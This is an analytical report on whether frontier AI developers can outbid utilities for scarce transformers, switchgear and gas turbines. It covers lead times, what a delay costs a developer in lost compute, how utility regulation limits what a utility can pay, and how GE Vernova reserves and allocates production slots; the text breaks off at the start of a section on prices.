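# Can frontier AI developers outbid utilities for scarce grid equipment?

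## The equipment, its buyers and the two claims in dispute

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, together with the cloud companies that build data centres for them. They do much of the training on training campuses, single sites where chips in several buildings can work together on one model for months. A large campus draws as much electricity as a city. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and its partners are building, will draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at its peak, as much as 313,000 median American homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

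Supplying that power to the chips requires large transformers, switchgear and, increasingly, new gas turbines. Since about 2021, demand for all of these has exceeded what factories can produce, and buyers now wait years for the biggest units. Utilities need the same equipment to keep the public grid running, and companies building solar farms, wind farms and gas plants need it too. AI developers have far more money than most of the other buyers, but there is a dispute over what that money can get them.

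### From the power plant to the chip

In a gas-fired power plant, a heavy-duty gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that turns a generator. One turbine usually produces hundreds of megawatts. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models designs in which the electricity leaves the generator at 13 to 19 kilovolts (kV), depending on the turbine.

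That voltage is too low to send power long distances efficiently. Power is voltage times current, so raising the voltage reduces the current needed to deliver the same power, and a wire's heat loss grows with the square of the current. Sending 1 GW over an ordinary three-wire AC line at 34.5 kV would take about 16,700 amperes in each wire. At 345 kV it would take about 1,670, and the same wire would lose a hundredth as much heat. The generator step-up transformer raises the voltage using a pair of copper windings around a shared steel core. The ratio of turns between the windings sets the ratio of the voltages.

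From there the power crosses the transmission grid, where other large power transformers connect lines of different voltages. The last one, in a substation at or near the campus, lowers the voltage again, to 34.5 kV in Newkirk and colleagues' design. Smaller transformers lower it to 480 volts for the data hall, and power supplies beside the servers convert the power to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

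Switchgear sits at the junctions along this path. It consists of the switches that route power and the breakers that cut off a faulty section before the damage spreads. No operator would energise a campus without it. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, put transformers in a wider class of equipment that changes voltage, controls the flow of power and keeps its waveform clean. They point out that planning models often assume this equipment will be available, though a finished power plant is useless until it has the equipment to connect.

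A campus can also generate its own electricity on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power because it does not pass through the public grid. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid connection could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines next to it, according to Works in Progress. In Newkirk and colleagues' on-site gas design, the generator's output rises only to 34.5 kV, so the campus does not need a transmission-voltage transformer. It still needs smaller transformers and switchgear, and the developer now has to queue for turbines as well.

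### How long buyers wait

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) has the most detailed public figures. It puts the average US wait from order to delivery in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer, 143 weeks for a generator step-up transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear. Both transformer waits had fallen slightly, from 138 and 148 weeks a quarter earlier. Articles published well into 2026, including The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, still quote the mid-2025 figure of 128 weeks as the current wait.

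Wood Mackenzie's newer analysis gives only a range, a wait of 18 to 36 months (78 to 156 weeks) for critical components, according to the American Public Power Association. The 2025 averages fall within that range, so it gives no reason to think the wait has changed much.

Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the typical transformer wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. The 2025 figure is about two and a half times the 2021 wait. Yao and Dvorkin cite a fourfold rise, to as much as two years, which implies a starting point closer to six months. The two baselines probably cover different mixes of units, since "transformer" can mean anything from a small unit on a pole to a machine weighing hundreds of tonnes.

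Estimates of the wait for the largest transformers vary. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, spoke of waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). PwC analysts estimate up to four years, according to pv magazine, and The Next Web reports three to five years for the very biggest units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The estimates differ partly because some are averages and others are worst cases. A large transformer ordered through the ordinary queue probably takes two to three years, and sometimes four.

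Size and customisation explain why these units take longest. Manufacturers mass-produce the small distribution transformers that serve local networks, and waits for those have eased since peaking above 100 weeks in 2023, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. They build each large power transformer to one project's specification and test it individually. Waits for switchgear are similarly split. Standard medium-voltage systems take 24 to 32 weeks, according to Rystad figures reported by Power Peak Digest, but The Next Web reports that some suppliers have effectively sold their output through 2028.

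Gas turbines are the scarcest equipment. Newkirk and colleagues cite quoted waits of four to seven years, depending on the turbine model. ScottMadden's *Large Loads and the Speed-to-Power Challenge* gives lead times of more than five years for some combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second, steam turbine.

A power transformer ordered in December 2026 at the 2025 average lead time would arrive in May 2029, and a generator step-up unit around the start of September 2029. Both could serve a campus that starts a training run in 2030. A heavy-duty turbine ordered on the same day would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. A developer that simply joins the queue now can therefore plan around the wait for transformers, but is unlikely to get a new heavy-duty turbine this decade.

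### Who is in the queue

The traditional buyers are utilities. Investor-owned utilities are companies that serve a territory at prices a regulator approves. ScottMadden estimates that they spent $208 billion on capital projects of every kind in 2025. There are also municipal utilities, which belong to towns and cities, and cooperative utilities, which belong to their customers. Many of these are small and have little influence with manufacturers. All utilities buy transformers to replace ageing ones as well as to serve new demand, so they cannot stop buying when prices rise.

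Independent developers build power plants and sell the output without running a local grid. Private companies organise and fund 88 percent of the large US power projects now in development, according to Works in Progress. Independent developers build most solar and wind farms, and every such plant needs a step-up transformer. Demand for these transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, the steepest rise of any equipment Wood Mackenzie tracks. Wood Mackenzie attributes the rise to renewables, so AI was not the main cause of the queue for step-up transformers.

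As recently as 2020, data centres accounted for just under 2 percent of the US electrical equipment market, according to the American Public Power Association, though Wood Mackenzie expects a dramatic rise. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that build data centres at the largest scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, ScottMadden reports. That money also has to pay for chips and buildings, not just transformers, but it is more than three times what the investor-owned utilities spent on everything in 2025.

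The last group is specialist data-centre builders such as Crusoe, which construct a campus and its power supply, then lease both to a hyperscaler or an AI company. The company that orders the equipment is therefore often not the one that will use the power. By SemiAnalysis's count, Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity in the first part of 2026. Of this, 2.7 GW was with the oil company Chevron, and well over 2 GW was through leases with Crusoe and similar firms.

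### The two claims

One side claims that, by a given date, a shortage of transformers, switchgear or turbines will keep the largest single training campus smaller than its developer would otherwise have built it, whatever price the developer offers. This report calls this the campus-cap claim.

The other side holds that shortages mainly slow the total buildout (the slowdown claim). It expects that by that date all the builders together will have brought less capacity into service than they wanted, but a well-funded developer will still have received the units for its largest campus roughly on time.

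Both sides can agree that the shortage is real and delays many projects, but they disagree about the largest site.

Both positions appear in the same 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI. It identified power as the first limit on the growth of training runs, the long computations that each produce one model, and found that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely possible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI doubted that supply could grow much faster, partly because of two-year waits for transformers, five-year connection queues and transmission lines that take ten years to build. It thought these obstacles might persist "even with substantial financial investments", an early version of the campus-cap claim. But it also expected that a company willing to pay for new power stations, and to plan three to five years ahead, could get significantly more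 power. To be cautious, Epoch AI left that possibility out of its main estimate and assumed that supply would not outgrow the forecasts of utilities and analysts, so the 5 GW figure is weak evidence for a hard ceiling. By December 2025 the group's researchers were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in a newsletter listed under Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Industry leaders often sound like supporters of the campus cap. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every future data centre will be power-limited. Works in Progress quotes both but blames the wait for grid connection rather than equipment. Before a plant or a campus can connect, the grid operator must study its effect on the network. The median power plant took 55 months to get through that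 process in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. A developer that already has a transformer on site still can't connect until the study is finished. Complaints about power are therefore evidence for an equipment cap only once someone has ruled out connection delays as the cause.

A national shortage also may not limit any single site. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity, which is a claim about the whole country. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* summarises a forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI that training one leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, while all AI in the United States could need more than 50 GW. One run would then use about 8 percent of the total, so a shortage could cut the total substantially without reducing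 the power available for that run.

The evidence so far slightly favours the slowdown claim. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while large transformers took more than two years to arrive. That growth would probably have faltered if shortages were capping the size of the largest site. But developers may have ordered the equipment for today's record sites before waiting times peaked, and nobody can observe how large those sites would have been if equipment had been easier to get.

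### Three ways to outbid

Yury Dvorkin, the co-author of the grid-equipment study, told Trapnell that utilities now "have to outbid other buyers", including data-centre developers who can pay a premium for speed (*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, 2026). In this market, "outbid" covers three different things, although the word suggests an auction.

In the ordinary sense, outbidding means paying more than other buyers for a production slot (a place in the factory's schedule) that the manufacturer has not yet sold. If the factory has sold all of its 2028 slots, the earliest slot a higher price can buy is in 2029.

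A buyer can also commit money earlier. Some pay a deposit under a slot reservation agreement, which holds a place in the queue before any firm order. Others order before they have a customer. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from the manufacturer GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft from them. An early buyer may pay no more per machine than anyone else, but it risks being stuck with equipment and no project. Some utilities also pay to reserve slots long before a project has approval, according to The Next Web. Buyers who commit early often pay extra as well, and pv magazine reports that some firms pay a premium for slots before they have settled on a site.

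Finally, a buyer can take over a slot that someone else holds, though direct evidence for this is thin. Giga Energy's *Lead time delays for data centers*, a vendor's blog post, describes late buyers as shopping for other people's cancelled orders. The Next Web notes that analysts suspect buyers have been booking the same capacity with several suppliers at once, so there are probably some cancellations. A cancelled transformer may be hard to reuse because the maker designed it for another project's voltage and rating. A slot for a unit not yet designed should be easier to transfer. Less visibly, an AI developer can leave the slot with its holder and sign a contract with that company. Microsoft's deal with Chevron let it benefit from a place in the queue that Chevron had secured by committing early, two years before.

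Who loses out depends on how a developer gets the equipment. If it pays a higher price, it takes the unit from a buyer who would have got it at the old price. If it commits early, everyone who orders afterwards waits longer, including utilities that could have matched the price but had no approval to spend. If it takes over a slot that the holder would otherwise have used, the buyers further back wait as long as before.

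## What earlier power is worth to an AI developer and what a utility can pay

To outbid others, a buyer has to spend money on a higher price, a deposit or a deal with whoever holds the slot. How much it should spend depends on its willingness to pay, which is the highest price at which it would still rather have the unit than wait or go without. If the buyer needs the unit in any case, the most it should pay for earlier delivery is the months saved multiplied by the value of a month.

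People who expect AI developers to win argue that a month without power costs a developer far more than the equipment that would end the wait, while a utility gains much less from getting the same unit a month sooner. When a factory has one production slot left to sell, the developer can therefore keep bidding after the utility gives up. The developer only has to win the next unit on sale and doesn't need to outspend every utility in the country. This argument assumes that the factory sells the slot to the highest bidder.

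A detailed study supports the claim about developers. The claim about utilities is weaker, because most utilities recover their spending from customers.

### How to price a delay

Newkirk and colleagues compared power supplies that take different lengths of time to build. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and simulated a data centre training AI models around the clock at the middle of each. Their main case has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) released in 2022. The 12,500 servers holding these chips draw up to 8.5 kilowatts each, or about 106 megawatts together. Cooling and a 5 percent safety margin bring the total to roughly 131 megawatts.

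The study gives this data centre four possible power supplies:

- **Grid connection.** The developer buys electricity at industrial rates after waiting 2.5 to 5 years to connect, depending on the state.
- **Off-grid gas with diesel backup.** This takes about four years. The turbine arrives after three, and 30 percent of the construction work has to follow its arrival.
- **Off-grid solar with batteries, using alternating current.** This takes two years.
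- **Off-grid solar with batteries, using direct current throughout.** This also takes two years. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the design does without inverters.

The usual way to compare such options is the levelised cost of energy, which is lifetime cost divided by lifetime energy delivered. It takes little account of when the energy starts to flow. Newkirk and colleagues therefore add a further cost, the value of lost compute, for every year before the power comes on:

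*value of lost compute = idle hours × number of GPUs × rental price of one GPU for one hour*

*speed-adjusted cost = (capital cost + running cost + value of lost compute) ÷ energy delivered*

Both halves of the second formula are sums over the project's life, discounted at 7 percent a year, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour ten years from now counts about half as much as one today.

The rental price of $2.40 per GPU-hour comes from a daily index on Bloomberg terminals, apparently the one that Silicon Data (2025) launched that May. An operator would do better to rent out a chip than to use it for a job worth less than $2.40 an hour, so even the least valuable job it runs should be worth at least that much. Newkirk and colleagues think $2.40 is a fair average for a hyperscaler with a mix of work, but probably too low for a company that only trains its own models.

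For convenience, Newkirk and colleagues wrote the formula to count lost compute from the first day of the project, although no developer would buy chips years before it could switch them on. Every design loses the first two years, so those years hardly affect the ranking. The designs differ because the slower ones add a further wait. The speed-adjusted figures are good for comparing options, but they are not prices anyone would pay for electricity.

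### What a year of speed does to the ranking

Grid power usually has the lowest ordinary levelised cost, and at large sites gas is cheaper than solar in most places. The direct-current solar design is on average 18 percent cheaper than the alternating-current one, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it is rarely the cheapest of the four options.

Adding lost compute reverses this. Direct-current solar becomes the cheapest option in 84.9 percent of locations, and the grid is cheapest in nearly all the rest. When Newkirk and colleagues reran the comparison with gas plants that take three years instead of four, solar's share fell to 55.6 percent, gas rose to 35.2 percent and the grid had 9.2 percent.

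The sensitivity tests, which change one assumption at a time for a site in south-eastern Colorado, are more useful for judging equipment prices. At that site, gas costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour before the adjustment for speed and $1.26 after it, while direct-current solar goes from 29 cents to 73. Raising the gas plant's capital cost by 20 percent adds only 1.3 cents to the adjusted figure, about 1 percent, but stretching the project from 4 years to 4.8 adds 28 cents. Because the adjusted figure rises linearly with capital cost, the plant could cost more than five times as much before the extra expense added as much as the ten-month delay.

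That result depends heavily on what a GPU-hour is worth. At $1 instead of $2.40, the adjusted cost of gas falls by half, and at $4 it rises by 58 percent. The choice between solar and the grid also depends on this value. In the median location, the two options are equally good for a developer at $1.61 per GPU-hour, and below that price it should wait for the grid.

The study leaves out the grid upgrades that a large campus can trigger, and it estimates the wait for a grid connection from the queue for power plants, because nobody has systematic data on the queue for large customers. The winning solar design relies on some protective equipment that is not yet on the market, so two years may be optimistic. On the other hand, the model assumes gas developers get their turbines in three years, when the quoted waits are four to seven. These problems matter for the map of winners, but much less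 for the finding that months of delay cost more than the equipment.

Even by this measure, there is a limit to what a developer should spend on power. Raising a site's uptime from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in compute, which covers the cost of a direct-current solar system nearly everywhere. Raising it further to 99.9 percent did not cover its cost in any location.

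### A gigawatt without power

If 100,000 GPUs need 131 megawatts, a full-size training campus of 1 GW can run about 763,000. At $2.40 an hour each, for 8,760 hours a year, they would earn about $16 billion a year, or $1.3 billion a month.

Newkirk and colleagues price large gas plants at $1,319 to $1,600 per kilowatt of capacity. Turbine prices have risen, so this estimate uses a more conservative $2,500. A 1 GW plant would then cost $2.5 billion, which is what the developer would forgo in about two months with its chips idle. If paying twice the normal price for the entire plant brought the campus forward by a year, the developer would spend an extra $2.5 billion to gain $16 billion.

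Suppose a campus needs ten large transformers at $10 million each. Paying double for all of them would add $100 million, which is about what the campus would lose in rent from a delay of a little over two days.

The rental price has changed since the study's index reading. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year contracts for an H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Transactions are the better guide, since a seller can advertise any price. At $2.74, the owner of a gigawatt of idle H100s forgoes $18.3 billion a year in rental revenue, or $1.5 billion a month.

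A new campus would hold newer chips, which earn more per unit of power. On 7 September 2026, Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and its H100 for $3.28, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200 earns about twice as much as the H100 but draws less than twice the power.

GPU rental prices could also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A developer ordering a turbine today has to guess what a GPU-hour will be worth when the turbine arrives around the end of the decade, and today's rental price is only a rough guide.

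### If the chips are not sitting idle

The $16 billion figure counts the whole rent as lost, which is a bigger problem than the choice of price. The developer loses the whole rent only if it has already paid for the chips and has nowhere else to run them. If it expects the delay, it can order the chips later or install them at another site. It then loses only its margin, which is the rent left after paying for the chips and everything else.

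Nobody outside these companies knows the margin exactly. If it is 30 percent, the loss from delaying a gigawatt of H100s rented at $2.40 an hour falls to $4.8 billion a year, or $0.4 billion a month. At $2.74 an hour, the loss is about $0.46 billion a month. The $2.5 billion gas plant then costs as much as about six months of delay, instead of two.

Long contracts offer a rough check on both the revenue and the margin. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for AI computing under contracts of different lengths. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and brings in $40 billion a year. That revenue matches what the provider CoreWeave earns per gigawatt on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts pay much less, from $9.7 billion a year per gigawatt in a deal between Microsoft and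 the data-centre company IREN to $18.7 billion in a deal between Nvidia and IREN. The $16 billion implied by Newkirk and colleagues' rental price is therefore toward the top of the range for five-year contracts.

Cape Fear Advisors also spread the cost of building a gigawatt over five years, which gives $8.6 to $11.4 billion a year. Nscale, another provider, averages $13.45 billion a year per gigawatt on its five-year contracts. That leaves 15 to 36 percent of revenue before running costs, so a 30 percent margin is plausible but somewhat generous. The Microsoft contract leaves almost nothing and may even lose money, although the buildings and power equipment will last well beyond five years.

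| What the developer loses on 1 GW | Per year | Per month | Delay that costs as much as a $2.5 billion gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue, at Huang's $40 billion a year | $40 billion | $3.3 billion | 3 weeks |
| All rent, H100s at $2.74 an hour | $18.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.6 months |
| All rent, H100s at $2.40 an hour | $16.0 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.9 months |
| 30% margin, H100s at $2.74 | $5.5 billion | $0.46 billion | 5.5 months |
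| 30% margin, H100s at $2.40 | $4.8 billion | $0.40 billion | 6.2 months |
| 30% margin on the lowest five-year contract | $2.9 billion | $0.24 billion | 10 months |

Even the margin may overstate the loss. If a campus that opens a year late can also close a year late, the developer has postponed its profit rather than lost it. Five years of profit at $4.8 billion a year is worth a little under $20 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, and delaying all of it by a month costs only about $110 million. Paying double for a $2.5 billion gas plant would then make sense only if it brings power nearly two years sooner.

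This low figure may be close to the truth for an ordinary data centre that rents out chips, but it fits the largest training campus badly. A developer builds that campus to train a better model than its rivals have, and a model that arrives a year late may be worth little, however long the campus keeps running. Newkirk and colleagues mention that slow builders lose competitive position to faster rivals, but they don't put a number on that loss, and rental prices can't reflect it. The developer would therefore probably pay well above the margin for its flagship site, though no market price shows how far above.

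The result for transformers holds under all of these adjustments. With a 30 percent margin, a developer that pays double for ten transformers recovers the extra $100 million if they arrive eight days sooner. If delay only postpones the profit, they have to arrive about four weeks sooner. Since the normal wait is more than two years, a developer has room to pay several times the going rate. The case for gas plants is weaker. A 50 percent surcharge, or $1.25 billion, has to save about three months at the 30 percent margin, and close to a year if the profit is only postponed. That is still plausible with a queue of four to seven years, but a finance department would question the expense.

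If delay costs a developer only its 30 percent margin, it loses 72 cents on each $2.40 GPU-hour, far below the $1.61 at which solar becomes a better choice than waiting for the grid at the median location. Such a developer should therefore wait for the grid in most of the country, which undercuts one of the study's headline results, that an expensive solar system won in 84.9 percent of locations. At the Colorado site, solar would still beat a four-year gas plant at any value above about 43 cents per GPU-hour. Getting power earlier is worth a surcharge on a transformer in almost any case, but it justifies a much more expensive power supply only when compute is very valuable.

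### A small part of the bill

The equipment also costs little compared with the campus it serves. If a one-gigawatt campus costs $50 billion, as Huang estimates, a $2.5 billion gas plant is 5 percent of that and the ten transformers are 0.2 percent. Doubling the price of the transformers would add another 0.2 percent, which is less than the ordinary error in estimating the budget.

A developer that has finished everything except the power connection is in the worst position. Tying up $50 billion at 7 percent costs $3.5 billion a year, or nearly $0.3 billion a month, and the chips lose value as well. On Cape Fear Advisors' five-year schedule, the campus would lose roughly $10 billion of its value in a year without earning anything. A developer can reschedule its chip orders three years before opening but not three months before, so it will pay more to avoid these losses as the date gets closer.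 By then, though, the factory has often sold every production slot that would help, so a higher bid gets the developer less than it would have earlier.

### Where a utility's money comes from

A state regulator, usually called a public utility commission, sets an investor-owned utility's prices to cover its running costs, the depreciation of its equipment, and a return on its investors' money. When the utility buys a transformer, the purchase price is added to the investment on which it earns that return, and customers pay it back over decades. Municipal and cooperative utilities have no outside shareholders, but they also recover their costs from the people they serve.

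Under this system a high price may not bother a utility much. Suppose it pays $15 million for a transformer that used to cost $10 million. With a 7 percent return and a 40-year life, the extra $5 million adds about $475,000 to the first year's bills before tax, or about 48 cents for each of a million customers. The utility's investors gain slightly, because they earn their return on $15 million instead of $10 million. Economists have known about this incentive to spend on equipment since the 1960s and call it the Averch–Johnson effect.

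A utility could therefore match a developer's very high price for transformers if its regulator agreed. But if a 1 GW gas plant costs $1.25 billion more than expected, the overrun adds about $129 a year to the bill of each of a million customers, by the same calculation with a 30-year life, and commissioners and politicians notice increases of that size.

Customers are already paying for part of the data-centre boom. *The supply crunch that could raise your electric bill* (Webb, 2026) describes utilities and data centres competing for the same turbines and transformers, which raises the price for everyone. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislature report that found new infrastructure for data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. As such increases accumulate, regulators will become less willing to approve more, so politics limits how much a utility can pass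 on to customers even where the law does not.

Utilities gain less than AI developers from faster delivery on ordinary expansion projects, but they can gain more when a transformer fails and there is no spare. In an ordinary project, a year's delay to a $10 million transformer costs the utility's investors about $700,000 in postponed earnings, while a delay to any one of the developer's ten transformers holds up a tenth of a $4.8 billion annual margin. Most of the harm from the utility's delay falls on its customers, who take no part in the negotiation. In an unplanned outage, grid planners commonly value the lost supply at several thousand dollars or more for each megawatt-hour that customers go without. An AI developer forgoes about $1,830 per megawatt-hour when H100s priced at $2.40 an hour sit idle. A utility trying to end a blackout therefore has good reason to outbid an AI developer,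 and its regulator would be unlikely to object.

### Permission and timing

A utility's main difficulty is justifying the spending. When it asks to recover a cost from customers, the commission can hold a prudence review, which examines whether a reasonable manager would have spent the money given what could have been known at the time. If the commission finds the spending imprudent, it can refuse to let the utility charge customers for it, and shareholders bear the loss. Many states also don't let a utility charge customers for an asset until it is in service.

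These rules discourage utilities from committing early. A utility and an AI developer might each consider a non-refundable $25 million deposit to hold a turbine slot for a plant that may never go ahead. If the utility's plant wins approval, the deposit becomes part of the plant's cost and earns only the ordinary return. If the commission rejects the plant, it may also rule that the deposit was reckless, and the shareholders would then lose all of it. For the developer, a delay of about two days to a 1 GW campus would lose $25 million in margin alone, so it can put deposits on several slots and write off the ones it doesn't use.

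Approval also takes time. A utility that wants a new power plant typically has to show the need for it in a long-term plan, which many states review every two or three years. It may then have to invite competing offers, and in many states it also needs a certificate before it can build. To recover the money, it usually has to go through a rate case, a formal hearing on prices that often lasts most of a year. Some states let a utility seek approval for a purchase in advance, which removes much of the risk that regulators will later refuse to let it recover the cost, but adds a proceeding before the purchase. An AI developer needs approval from its board, or perhaps only from an executive for a $100 million order.

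The burden is lighter for transformers. Utilities routinely replace them out of general capital budgets, and commissions mostly review that spending afterwards, in bulk. A utility can therefore order a replacement about as quickly as anyone else if it knows it will need one. It is at a disadvantage when the need is uncertain, for example when the transformer would go in a substation for a factory or housing development that might not be built. Municipal utilities are often also bound by public purchasing rules, which can require them to collect competing bids and favour the cheapest, and a seller with a full order book has little reason to wait for that process.

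Offering a surcharge alone therefore gives developers less of an advantage over utilities than their wealth suggests. A utility can often match the higher price for a transformer it plainly needs, so the two bids just push the price up. The developer's advantage is greater when the seller wants a commitment now for delivery in three years, because the developer can sign before it is sure of its plans. Developers can both pay more and commit earlier for turbines, since the sums are large enough to concern a regulator and the approvals take longest. But some utilities already reserve slots before their projects have approval. If more commissions agreed in advance to let utilities recover such deposits from customers, utilities could remove much of the developers' advantage in the transformer queue without matching their wealth.

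## How manufacturers reserve, price and allocate production slots

An early deposit helps a buyer only because manufacturers sell their output years ahead, under contracts that limit what a richer buyer can do later. The best-documented case is GE Vernova, an American maker of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that General Electric spun off in 2024. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, discusses the company's order queue with investment analysts every quarter.

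### What a turbine reservation commits each side to

Under a slot reservation agreement, GE Vernova holds factory capacity for delivery in an agreed period. Press reports have put the buyer's deposit at 20 to 25 percent of the equipment's value. On the October 2025 results call, finance chief Ken Parks described the upfront cash as a "measurable amount" but gave no percentage (*GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

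GE Vernova's cash flow is compatible with the reported deposits of 20 to 25 percent. The company signed 20 GW of turbine orders and reservations in the second quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). At about $750 per kilowatt, a late-2025 price derived below, deposits at those rates would total $3 billion to $3.75 billion. Working capital contributed $6.4 billion in cash that quarter, mainly through down payments on turbines and orders for grid equipment. That sum also includes payments for other products and later instalments, so it isn't enough to confirm the percentage.

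GE Vernova holds the slot while the buyer puts together the rest of the project. It counts the turbine as a firm order only when the buyer has hired a construction contractor, can show where the gas will come from and is making progress on permits. Strazik said many customers pay enough on the first day for the company to book an order immediately. The company waits because gas plants are hard to build and it expects some delivery dates to move.

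If a buyer withdraws, GE Vernova keeps the payments made at reservation and at order. A cancellation does the company little harm as long as other buyers are waiting, because it can resell the slot, probably at a higher price while prices are rising.

The rules on transfer are less clear, because most of these contracts are private. Buyers of large machinery commonly need the seller's consent to transfer their rights. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) described a more flexible arrangement that it was negotiating with hyperscalers. Each hyperscaler would commit to a minimum volume for 2031 to 2035 and decide later where the turbines go and who builds and runs the plants. Strazik expected to sign at least two such deals in 2026. These contracts would let buyers move turbines from one project to another.

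A transferred slot also has to suit the new site. The largest turbines spin at a speed that matches the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in the United States and 50 in most of the world. GE Vernova has recently sold its biggest model to buyers in Poland, Kuwait and Malaysia, which all use 50 hertz. A developer in Texas could use one of those slots only if the factory could build a 60-hertz version instead.

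### How utilities hold transformer capacity

A framework agreement lets a utility book manufacturing capacity before it has finished its designs. For example, a utility may know that it will need 20 large transformers over the next five years, but not the exact voltage and rating of each. The utility gives the manufacturer a forecast, and the two agree on delivery times and usually on how to set the price. When the utility needs a unit, it sends the specification and places an order. Contracts differ in what the utility owes if it orders fewer units than it forecast.

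GE Vernova sells most of its North American transformers through Prolec GE, a former joint venture it has fully owned since early 2026. Several utilities have framework agreements with Prolec that let them place orders with delivery times already fixed. In mid-2025, Prolec had about $4 billion of firm orders, not counting these agreements. A transformer maker's published backlog can therefore understate how much of its future output it has already promised.

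These agreements suit utilities, which buy the same kinds of equipment every year. An AI developer building its first campus has no such buying history with the manufacturer. But a framework agreement doesn't guarantee a utility all the equipment it wants. In December 2025, Strazik said that GE Vernova's largest American utility customers were forecasting more demand under their agreements than the company's planned investment would cover.

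A late buyer with money has more options for transformers than for turbines, because more companies make transformers. Strazik called grid equipment a much more open field, and an analyst at the same event pointed to Chinese, Korean and Brazilian manufacturers adding capacity in North America. GE Vernova can now sell American customers transformers from its factories abroad. Its agreement with its former partner in Prolec had largely prevented this. It booked $800 million of such orders in the first half of 2026. Before the Prolec takeover, Strazik said this capacity would be most useful, and would raise profits, where customers especially valued fast delivery.

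In that case, a developer that pays for speed gets a transformer from a factory with spare capacity, and no utility has to give up a slot. Data centres' share of Prolec's sales rose from 10 percent in 2024 to nearly 20 percent in 2025, according to Utility Dive, so the utilities' head start hasn't kept new buyers out.

### GE Vernova's turbine queue

The queue for gas turbines has roughly doubled in a year. GE Vernova (2026) reported that firm orders and reservations together rose from 83 to 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and they reached 116 GW in the second.

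| End of | Firm orders | Reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 29 GW | 25 GW | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | about half | about half | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW |

(The company rounds its figures, so the first row doesn't add up exactly.)

GE Vernova's 116 GW gas turbine backlog would take almost six years to build at the current production rate of 20 GW a year. The company's planned production increases would cut that to about four and a half years. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that by July 2026 the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

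GE Vernova's queue still appears to be growing, based on its third-quarter results. The Russian trade site ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports 52 GW of new turbine agreements in the first nine months of the year and a forecast of at least 130 GW under contract by the end of December, up from 125 GW in the July forecast. Adding 52 GW to the 83 GW under contract at the start of the year and subtracting likely shipments gives a little over 120 GW at the end of September.

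*GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) puts GE Vernova's total backlog at $197 billion. That total is a poor guide to the wait for a turbine because it covers every product the company sells and includes $93 billion of service work.

GE Vernova's main rivals in large turbines are Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Siemens Energy also sells reservations, so a buyer that can't get a slot from GE Vernova faces a similar system there. Strazik said in December 2025 that GE Vernova's share of the American market was above its already high historical level, while competitors were winning many of the orders in 50-hertz countries. American campuses therefore depend more on GE Vernova's queue than on any other manufacturer's.

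Buyers do have other suppliers to choose from, however. ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi is modernising its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centres, and that Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer, has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders. A buyer that can't get an early slot from one of the three big manufacturers may have more success approaching a newer one than raising its bid.

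### What has happened to prices

GE Vernova made its first substantial price increase of this boom in May 2024, and customers didn't sign at the new level until November. It raised prices again that December and several times during 2025, with the largest gains in the fourth quarter.

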